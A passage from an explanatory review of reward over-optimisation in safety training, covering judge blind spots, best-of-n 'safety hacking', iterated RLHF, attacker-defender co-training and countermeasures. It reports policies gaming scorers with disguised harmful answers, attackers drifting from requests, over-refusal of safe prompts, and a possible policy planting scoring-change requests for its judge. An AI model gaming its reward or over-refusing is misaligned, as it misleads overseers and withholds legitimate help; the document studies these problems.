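Reference judges make mistakes too, so two annotators read 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with a stronger KL penalty. Qwen3Guard labelled 18 of these answers unsafe after Jev confidently passed them. In the final human labels, only two of the 18 were harmful, or eight of 60 when answers that Qwen3Guard labelled controversial are included. Counting every flagged answer as a real miss would therefore overstate the problem seven- to ninefold.

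If that proportion holds generally, missed harm at the end of these runs was closer to 0.1 per cent of answers than to the measured 1 per cent. But the audit doesn't show whether missed harm fell during training, because nobody read answers from the early steps. In one of the audited runs, the rate measured by Qwen3Guard fell from 1.69 to 1.04 per cent. If people had judged only 5 per cent of the early misses harmful, compared with 11 per cent of the late ones, the true rate would have risen slightly.

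The human labels are uncertain. Agreement between the two annotators was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never both called a confident miss harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. Counting an answer as harmful if either annotator said so raises the harmful share of the 60 flagged answers from 13 to 33 per cent. Many of the misses may be borderline cases on which people disagree.

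### Would a stronger judge catch the misses?

The audit found ten confident misses, including some that Qwen3Guard had also labelled safe. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them. Two much newer and stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

Stronger judges were more useful where Jev's classification was uncertain. Among the uncertain answers in the audit, GPT-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine harmful ones and 58 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the harmful ones and 26 per cent of the harmless ones. In two Llama runs, using GPT-4o-mini to judge uncertain answers during training gave no clear gain in safety over Jev alone, and the policy refused more harmless requests.

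Other safety classifiers have similar blind spots. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard so that each was uncertain as often as Jev. Of the 30 harmful answers in WildGuardTest that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have confidently passed only about three of them.

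*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern outside safety. The study compared human grades with those that Jev and three inexpensive language models gave to essays, chatbot replies and other texts, using written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96 per cent of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. More expensive models gave no larger gain.

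Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. On criteria with graded levels, the judges in that study agreed with one another more than with the human raters, who Rao and Callison-Burch suggest may have followed unwritten conventions. If human labels are wrong or idiosyncratic, several sensible judges will appear to make the same mistake. The safety audit's annotators rarely agreed, so its results are ambiguous in the same way.

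Shared errors weaken the case for using one automated judge to supervise another. They also affect the Jev study's measurements, because neither the share nor the amount includes harm that Jev and both reference judges miss.

### The cost in helpfulness and over-refusal

The table gives results at the end of training, with the two seeds separated by a slash. The last column shows how often gpt-oss preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 805 ordinary instructions.

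| Policy and reward | Harmful requests carried out (%) | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard (%) | Preferred to original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama, binary | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Llama, probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
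| Qwen, probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

Without a helpfulness score, both policies became much less helpful. On harmless prompts, the reward depended only on whether the policy refused, so a brief, poor answer could score as well as a thorough one. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283.

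To correct this, Lee and colleagues asked Jev to rate each answer to a harmless prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The reward on those prompts became

r = (expected rating) / 4 − p(refusal)

This made Llama more helpful than the original model, as judged by gpt-oss, though nobody checked gpt-oss's preferences against people's. Qwen regained most of the helpfulness it had lost. Llama gave longer answers but still carried out fewer harmful requests than with the safety reward alone.

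Over-refusal remained a problem. One of the Qwen runs with a helpfulness score refused 70 per cent of the safe but dangerous-looking prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 18 per cent before training. The other run refused 27 per cent. With such large differences between seeds, two runs per setting are too few to compare rewards reliably on this measure.

Results also varied widely within runs. One Llama policy trained on the probability carried out 1.3 per cent of the *HarmBench* requests after 200 steps and 15.3 per cent after 300. Another, trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, carried out 73.0 per cent after 100 steps and 7.7 per cent at the end. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend testing several saved versions of a policy, not just the last.

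### Selecting answers without training

Undetected harm can also grow even when the policy stays the same. In some systems that use best-of-n sampling, a safety classifier filters the answers before a reward model picks the best of those that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the classifier but is unsafe.

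The remaining harm can have two causes. The classifier lets some unsafe answers through, which is called contamination. The reward model may then score those answers higher than the safe ones, which is called amplification. Generating more answers makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate an unsafe one.

In their simulation, each answer has a 39 per cent chance of being safe and accepted, a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe but accepted, and a 60 per cent chance of being rejected. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe answers and 1.0 on unsafe ones. With one answer per prompt, about 2 per cent of the accepted answers were unsafe. With 8,192 answers per prompt, the system returned an unsafe answer 99.96 per cent of the time. Picking at random from the accepted answers kept the unsafe rate near its starting level. When the reward model's errors were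 equally large for both groups, the unsafe rate fell to zero by 32 answers per prompt, because unsafe answers had lower true quality and the reward model's scores now reflected that.

The arithmetic is simple when a wrongly accepted answer outscores every safe one. If such an answer appears with probability q each time, the chance of returning one after N tries is at least

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1 per cent, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is 63 per cent after 100 tries and 99 per cent after 500. Making q smaller only delays the failure. If q is one in 1,000, the chance reaches 95 per cent after about 3,000 tries, even though the classifier and the reward model could both have a tiny average error.

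Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked the rest with the helpfulness reward model from *Safe RLHF*. They used the *HarmBench* classifier to identify unsafe answers. Safety hacking rose from 9.1 per cent with one answer per prompt to 13.4 per cent with 256. With 256 answers, the filter left no safe answer to choose in only 1.6 per cent of cases. In another 11.7 per cent, a safe answer was available but the reward model ranked an unsafe one above it.

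With the same answers and filter, switching to a different reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend and brought safety hacking down to 6.8 per cent at 256 answers. The *Safe RLHF* reward model learned helpfulness separately from harm, so it may favour answers that comply with dangerous requests. Skywork more often gave its highest scores to safe answers. The same safety classifier can therefore be adequate with one reward model but not with another, and you can't tell which from its error rate alone.

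The real effect was far smaller than the simulated one, and it depends on an automated judge's labels. When ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, was the filter, the rise was smaller still, from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent. The theory also assumes that the system generates each answer independently. Wachi and colleagues suspect the problem could be worse if the system used earlier scores to guide its next attempt, but they have not tested this.

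A selection method that spreads its choices over many accepted answers, instead of always taking the top one, kept safety hacking closer to the rate for random selection. That helped with the *Safe RLHF* reward model. With Skywork, it led to more unsafe answers than taking the top one did (8.7 per cent compared with 6.8), because Skywork ranked safe answers higher and the method gave up some of that benefit.

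## What does repeating the training loop correct, and what does it preserve?

Lee and colleagues kept Jev frozen throughout training, so it would have missed the same kinds of harm in the last step as in the first. Iterated RLHF retrains the scorer between rounds, which can correct its errors, but only if the new labels contain information the old scorer lacked.

### Fixed and retrained scorers, round by round

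With a hand-written scorer, every round uses the same rules. If the KL penalty is still measured against the original model, the best possible policy is the same as before, and more training can only bring the trained policy closer to it. If the developers reset the reference to the latest model, the same rewards push the policy further in the same direction.

In the earlier worked example with the phrase matcher, 9.3 per cent of answers are harmful after one round at β = 0.25. A second round with a reset reference point lowers that to 6.3 per cent, and almost all of these answers are a refusal phrase followed by harmful content. Further rounds can't lower the share below 6.25 per cent, because the phrase matcher gives this kind of answer the same reward as a clean refusal. A person who read the answers could spot the problem and rewrite the rule, but the loop doesn't include that step.

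Retraining the reward model on the trained policy's answers can correct errors that the policy learned to exploit. In the same example, a learned scorer badly overrated one rare harmful answer, and at β = 0.1 the policy learned to give that answer 87 per cent of the time. A sample of 1,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy would have had less than a one-in-five chance of including the rare answer. Among 1,000 pairs from the trained policy, about 205 compare it with a clean refusal. If annotators choose the refusal and the new reward model lowers the rare answer's score to 0, a policy retrained from the original model will give harmful answers about 0.1 per cent of the time.

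Most of the other new pairs are wasted. About three quarters compare the rare answer with itself, which gives the reward model no information. If the policy gave that answer 99 per cent of the time, only about two pairs in 100 would compare it with anything else. Labelling therefore works best before a policy has settled completely on one exploit.

The new labels also leave gaps, because the trained policy almost never gives the plain harmful answer that made up 60 per cent of the original model's output. The new pairs alone might therefore contain no evidence that this answer is bad. If a reward model trained only on them scored the answer as highly as a clean refusal, the restarted policy would be harmful about 65 per cent of the time. Keeping the old comparisons in the reward model's training data guards against this.

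These calculations assume that annotators judge correctly and that the reward model learns exactly what their labels imply. Experiments on real models test how far the argument holds.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, because its reward models had become unreliable at high scores. In one test, the researchers split their preference comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one of the two to train a policy. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other model did.

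Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. A policy trained to score highly should produce more of these answers, so they had crowdworkers chat with each new policy and pick the better of two replies. They added these choices to the existing data, then trained new reward models and new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons informative.

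They also ran a controlled test with two policies of 52 billion parameters, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One policy's comparisons used only the original model's answers. The other's used equal parts of the original model's answers, answers selected by best-of-n sampling, and answers from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come from having more data. But the test can't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-n selection, because the mixture included both.

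This work provides little evidence on whether repeated rounds improve safety. The weekly data contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from attempts to elicit harm, and the controlled test covered only helpfulness.

Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, they were told to choose the more harmful of two replies, which let them explore the model's failures in depth. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy learned from this data what to avoid, but not how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Repeating the training loop with the same instructions would not have fixed this. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers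 choose the best reply in future.

A reward model can go out of date quickly. The more recent *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of training for deployed chat models meant to be engaging. On later batches of comparisons, existing reward models picked the preferred reply 55 to 60 per cent of the time for one type of chat data and 50 to 55 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy on a batch rose once the training data included it. The initial accuracy may have been low partly because better replies are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, but it was 74 per cent accurate on answers from the original model and 67 per cent accurate on answers from the weekly policies.

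### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues studied the loop under controlled conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators and also provided the gold reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Each of the four rounds used 6,000 steps of PPO and 1,000 newly labelled pairs of answers from the latest policy. The researchers started every new reward model from the same checkpoint. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next, using eight random seeds for nearly every setting.

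| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | Newest only; all so far; a fixed-size sample from every round | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; average or lowest score from all of them; one model with averaged weights | Similar results with the smaller reward models |
| Policy at the start of a round | Original model; last round's policy; a blend | Restarting from the original was most robust |

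In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply and turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at large distances, whichever comparisons the researchers used.

The runs that used only the newest comparisons give the clearest evidence that fresh labels help. Their fourth reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, just as the first one had, so the improvement must have come from which answers those comparisons covered. In the runs that kept all the comparisons, the fourth reward model learned from 4,000, so some of its further advantage may come from having more data. Wolf and colleagues don't report a single-round run with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have measured that effect.

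Combining reward models was a poor substitute for combining data when the models were small. At 160 million parameters, however, using the average or lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the comparisons by the fourth round.

For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had changed enough.

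Starting each round from the previous policy carried over the damage from over-optimisation. Those policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training, which leaves little for a better reward model to reinforce. Starting from a blend of old and new policies led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. Restarting from the original model avoids the problem but discards whatever the previous policy had learned.

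Such a loop isn't guaranteed to settle. An earlier theory of predictions that change what they predict calls a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. Repeated retraining reaches a stable point quickly if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition. A scorer that has stopped changing also isn't necessarily accurate, since a phrase matcher stays the same from round to round however many errors it contains.

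These models were tiny by current standards, and the instructions covered general helpfulness rather than harmful requests. The labels also contained no disagreement. Because the gold model also scored the results, the experiment could not reveal that model's mistakes.

### When the labels carry the error

In the study, a fixed gold model supplied the labels, and the reward model agreed with it more closely with each round. If a fixed labeller makes mistakes, the same process should teach them to the reward model.

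Suppose a phrase matcher labels the preference pairs. A clean refusal and a disguised harmful answer both contain a refusal phrase, so the matcher can only choose between them at random, and the reward model learns to score them equally. The matcher also always prefers the disguised answer to safe advice that contains no refusal phrase. It labels fresh pairs from later policies in the same way, so retraining can correct the reward model's errors in copying the matcher but not the matcher's own errors. The experiments described here don't test this argument, since none of them used a phrase matcher to label preferences.

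Labels can also pass on a bias that the labeller doesn't share. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to link quality with an irrelevant word. On prompts containing "can you", it tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

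In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. When the two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 77 per cent of such pairs. PPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 per cent to nearly 100.

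This resembles the earlier example of a reward model that learns to reward apologies because good answers happen to contain them. New rounds don't automatically break the link, because the policy keeps producing the word and the quality together. Hahm and colleagues report that existing remedies, including iterated RLHF, failed to solve the problem without making answers worse. They created the link deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

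Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even strengthen a reward model's errors. A policy's answers earn reward now and also become training data for the next reward model. Standard algorithms consider only the first effect. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that a policy which took both into account would maximise

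r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

where r is the current reward, I describes how adding the answer to the training data would shift the reward model's parameters, and g gives the direction of shift that would raise the policy's average reward. If an answer is overrated and the labels are accurate, labelling it will lower later scores, so the second term counts against it. A policy trained without this term keeps exploiting the overrated answers, and those answers then dominate the data for the next reward model.

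In small experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that accurate labels were especially likely to make a reward model worse when the model was too simple to represent what people want. Such a model can't fit every answer at once, so the mix of answers in its training data determines where it makes mistakes. Gauthier and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the missing term as a penalty, and report that this prevented the collapse in a 1-billion-parameter language model.

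Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, so the collapse is not inevitable. Their best runs kept comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the policy, which prevents the newest exploit from dominating the data.

Developers can also adapt a reward model to a changed policy without collecting new data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to existing comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. On summarisation and chatbot data, this worked significantly better than standard RLHF. Reweighting makes better use of existing labels, but if no comparison includes the rare harmful answer, there is no relevant comparison to reweight.

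### When the attacks adapt too

Training prompts can also become too easy for a safety policy. Once the policy refuses every harmful request in the set, it learns little from them, while people keep inventing new ways to phrase such requests. Several groups therefore train a second model, the attacker, to rewrite requests so that the policy, or defender, handles them badly.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train an attacker and a defender in alternation, freezing one while the other trains. The defender gains points if the classifier Qwen3Guard rates its response safe and loses them if it rates the response unsafe or controversial. The defender also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a small term for correct formatting.

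If the safety and refusal terms are each worth one point, a harmful request earns the defender 2 for a refusal, 0 for a safe answer that doesn't refuse and −2 for a harmful answer. The attacker gets −2, 0 and 2 for the same outcomes. An attacker whose requests keep being refused can therefore raise its score from −2 to 0 by turning the request into something innocent that the defender will answer. The defender's score then falls from 2 to 0, even though the new question is harmless, because it is still scored under the original request's harmful label. The published reward has no term for preserving the request's meaning.

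Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, describe this kind of drift as reward hacking by the attacker. When they rewarded their attacker only for responses that the judge classified as unsafe, some of its prompts produced responses that scored well but no longer matched the original request. Training a defender on those prompts could leave the intended weakness unfixed.

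Their remedy sets the attacker's reward to 0 unless its prompt is similar enough to the original request. For prompts that pass this check, the reward is 0 for a safe response, ½ for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one. Earlier methods compared the request with the response, which meant running the target model even on prompts that had drifted from the request. The similarity check is also a proxy, and an attacker might learn to keep the wording while changing the meaning. *CHASE* (2026) instead uses a separate judge to compare the content of the defender's answer with the intent of the original request.

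In Zhang and colleagues' system, the defender is a small model that writes a short text to place before the user's prompt, and the target model stays unchanged. If trained only on harmful requests, the defender too could learn a familiar shortcut and write the same refusal instruction every time. The researchers therefore added school maths problems and gave the defender credit only if the target model still answered them correctly. This prevents blanket refusal, but maths problems look nothing like attacks, so the reward doesn't train the defender to allow harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

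In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a judge assesses an agent's safety and task completion separately, across everything the agent does. The judge is also instructed to ignore any requests in the agent's record to change the scoring rules. Without that instruction, a policy might learn to write such requests.

MAGIC produced large gains on its main tests. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of disguised attacks from WildGuardTest fell from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent. However, Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and judged those tests. With GPT-4o as the judge, success rates for five automated attack methods on *HarmBench* requests fell from 44–75 per cent to 11–55 per cent. These gains are smaller but more convincing, because neither GPT-4o nor the attack methods were used in training.

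The next table shows how much the attacker contributed. Qwen3Guard is again the judge, and the first two columns use disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes from WildJailbreak.

| Training of the defender | Disguised attacks that succeeded (%) | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
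| Attacker present but frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Attacker trained alongside | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

Training the attacker did not make the defender safer on this test. More attacks succeeded against the full method than against either simpler version, but the full method refused fewer harmless requests. It may refuse fewer because the attacker also rewrites harmless requests and earns reward when the defender refuses them, which gives the defender practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Wen and colleagues describe the run without an attacker as using only harmful prompts, which might explain some of that version's refusals of harmless requests.

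Adaptive prompts don't change what the judge can detect. Wen and colleagues prove that if training reaches an ideal equilibrium, every response the defender gives will be safe. They define "safe" as a reward of at least zero, so the guarantee covers only harm that Qwen3Guard detects. The attacker also gets no extra reward for provoking harm that Qwen3Guard misses, because the judge records a safe response. Training therefore does little to make the attacker look for such harm or the defender avoid it. This follows from the reward formula, and Wen and colleagues did not test it by having people read the responses.

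Training the judge along with the policy might help, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two can converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also concludes that a system that generates all its own reward signals still needs preference data from people.

### What a clean comparison would need

A direct test would start several runs from the same policy, with the same prompts, update algorithm and number of training steps, changing only the scorer. At least five versions of the scorer seem necessary.

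| Scorer in later rounds | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Phrase matcher, unchanged | Shows what extra optimisation does without new information |
| Learned reward model, frozen after round one | Separates the effect of retraining from the type of scorer |
| Reward model retrained on human labels of the original policy's answers | Measures the effect of having more labels |
| Reward model retrained on human labels of the latest policy's answers | Measures the effect of labelling the policy's current behaviour |
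| Reward model retrained on the phrase matcher's labels of those same answers | Tests whether the labeller's errors survive |

The third and fourth versions would need equal numbers of new labels. All five would need the same starting point for the policy in each round, since Wolf and colleagues found that this choice can decide whether a run recovers. To find out whether undetected harm was growing, people would have to read answers from every round, including some that every automated judge had passed. They would also have to count refusals of safe prompts that look dangerous. The large differences between seeds in the Jev study suggest that two runs per version would be too few.

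No study published by early October 2026 appears to have made this comparison for safety. The safety gains over the three rounds of *Safe RLHF* don't show how much retraining the scorers contributed. Wolf and colleagues came closest to the necessary design, but they tested helpfulness rather than safety and used a simulated annotator.

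## Which measures limit over-optimisation, and how well do they work?

Fresh labels take time and money to collect, so developers also try to limit over-optimisation within a single training run. They can restrict how much the policy changes, stop training early, combine several scorers or watch for signs that the policy has begun to exploit a scorer.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

A limit on KL divergence caps how common any group of answers can become. To raise a group's probability from p to q, the policy has to move at least

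q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

nats. With a limit of 1 nat, an answer that starts at one in 10,000 can reach at most 16 per cent. The disguised harmful answers in the phrase-matching example started at 2 per cent and could reach 43. The limit therefore gives more protection against rare failures than against ones the starting policy already produces fairly often.

Real policies often move much further than 1 nat from their starting point. Wolf and colleagues trained some past 200 nats. At that distance the cap barely restricts a policy, which could give every user an answer that originally had a probability of one in 10^86. A KL penalty doesn't set a firm limit either, because the policy keeps moving as long as the added reward outweighs the added penalty. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even a policy that stays very close to its starting point may score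 higher without getting any better.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like early stopping. It also made the proxy more misleading, because at any given distance, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it but no higher gold scores.

Best-of-n sampling both improves and over-optimises at much smaller distances from the initial policy than reinforcement learning does, so a stopping distance that works for one method won't suit the other. The proxy score is also a poor guide to when to stop, since it can keep rising after the gold reward has started to fall. Early stopping needs a signal that the policy has not trained on.

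The signal used to decide when to stop training also has to differ enough from the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the same policies with a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the models that supplied the reward, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. A developer who relied on the larger reward model could have stopped training too late.

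Stopping training at the right time can matter a great deal for safety. In the Jev study, one Llama policy became much more likely in its last 100 training steps to carry out harmful requests, and only a test separate from the training reward showed this.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways:

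- mean: the average of the five scores
- worst case: the lowest of the five
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the five

The table applies these to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Safe advice | 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
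| Harmful answer that one model overrates | 7.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Harmful answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Averaging the five models' scores lets a single large error rank a harmful answer above both the advice and the refusal. The other two methods correct this, but the worst-case method, which uses the lowest score, also ranks the advice below the refusal because one model scores the advice low. In safety training, this could encourage over-refusal. None of the three methods helps when all five models make the same mistake.

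Taking the lowest score from several reward models only makes sense if their scores share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Neither conservative method led to over-optimisation, but using the ensemble's mean reward did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

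The conservative methods reduced over-optimisation under PPO but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model had needed a weight twenty times as large. Ensembles of four or five reward models generally did better than ensembles of three. None of these experiments used safety data, and a gold model supplied all the labels.

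### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

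Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. On a summarising task with the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model chose summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90 per cent with one whose members were pretrained separately.

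Even the most varied ensembles didn't prevent all reward hacking. About 8 per cent of answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training on the ensemble's score, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same mistaken way once the policy had moved far from their training data, so low disagreement between them doesn't mean that a score is right.

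Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including ensembles that share most of one network and models that average the weights of several others. These designs have less of the independence that made separate pretraining useful.

### An information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues tried to make a single reward model harder to exploit. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for predicting people's choices and charges it for the information it keeps about the answer:

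average of log P(preferred answer wins) − β · (information kept)

The reward model keeps a detail such as length only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. This should remove features that have little to do with the labels, but it can't determine which of two features matters when they always occur together, as harmlessness and apologies did in an earlier example.

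The compressed representation also provides a way to detect hacking. Answers from the starting policy form a cloud with centre μ and covariance Σ. For a new answer with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

which measures how far the answer lies from the centre, allowing for the cloud's spread in each direction. If the cloud is roughly normal, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a distance that large. Miao and colleagues flag answers for which this is below 1 per cent, so about one in 100 of the starting policy's own answers would be false alarms. The flagged share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacked answers appeared. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

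They also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward to discourage such answers directly. The next table covers prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the named method won and lost, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | InfoRM against ordinary reward model with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against ordinary reward model with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against InfoRM with KL penalty |
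|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

Without any penalty, InfoRM lost more often than it won on two of the four policies. With the distance penalty, it had a clear lead on all four. But when both sides used InfoRM, the distance penalty beat the KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points on safety prompts, compared with 34 to 46 on helpfulness prompts. A KL penalty therefore provided most of the benefit for safety.

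InfoRM with the distance penalty also beat worst-case ensembles, winning 51 to 62 per cent of comparisons and losing 11 to 15 per cent. Those ensembles seem to have been used without a KL penalty, though Coste and colleagues had found that they need one under PPO. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair, so the results don't measure how often any policy gave a harmful answer or refused a safe request.

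### Recovering the reward from the policy

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward. They work out what reward would explain the change in the policy's answers, find the part of that reward linked to hacking, and retrain the policy without that part.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this possible, because it can be solved for the reward:

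R(y) = β · log[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + a constant

In the phrase-matching example, the share of clean refusals tripled and the share of plain harmful answers fell to about an eighteenth of its starting value. At β = 0.25, clean refusals must therefore have earned 0.25 × log(3 × 18), or about 1, more reward than plain harmful answers, which matches the actual difference. The share of disguised harmful answers also tripled, so they must have earned the same reward as clean refusals. Someone could find this flaw from the changes in share, without seeing the list of phrases.

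Real answers are too varied to count like this. Beigi and colleagues instead train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. To do this well, the network has to learn which features became more common during the policy's training. In tests with five known reward models, the network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true scores.

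A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks each score into contributions from a small number of features. The researchers supply examples of hacked answers and flag any feature whose contribution to those answers' scores is at least two standard deviations above its normal level. For an over-cautious policy, they flagged 19 features, which corresponded to refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases.

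The table compares ways of using this information with simpler measures. The gap column comes from a separate experiment with a known gold reward, and the other two columns come from the over-cautious policy.

| Method | Gap between proxy and gold reward | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.86 | 23.4 | 89.8 |
| KL penalty | 1.42 | 18.2 | 88.2 |
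| Length penalty | 1.32 | 16.8 | 89.0 |
| InfoRM | 1.08 | 14.5 | 90.5 |
| Reward without flagged features | 0.62 | 10.8 | 90.8 |
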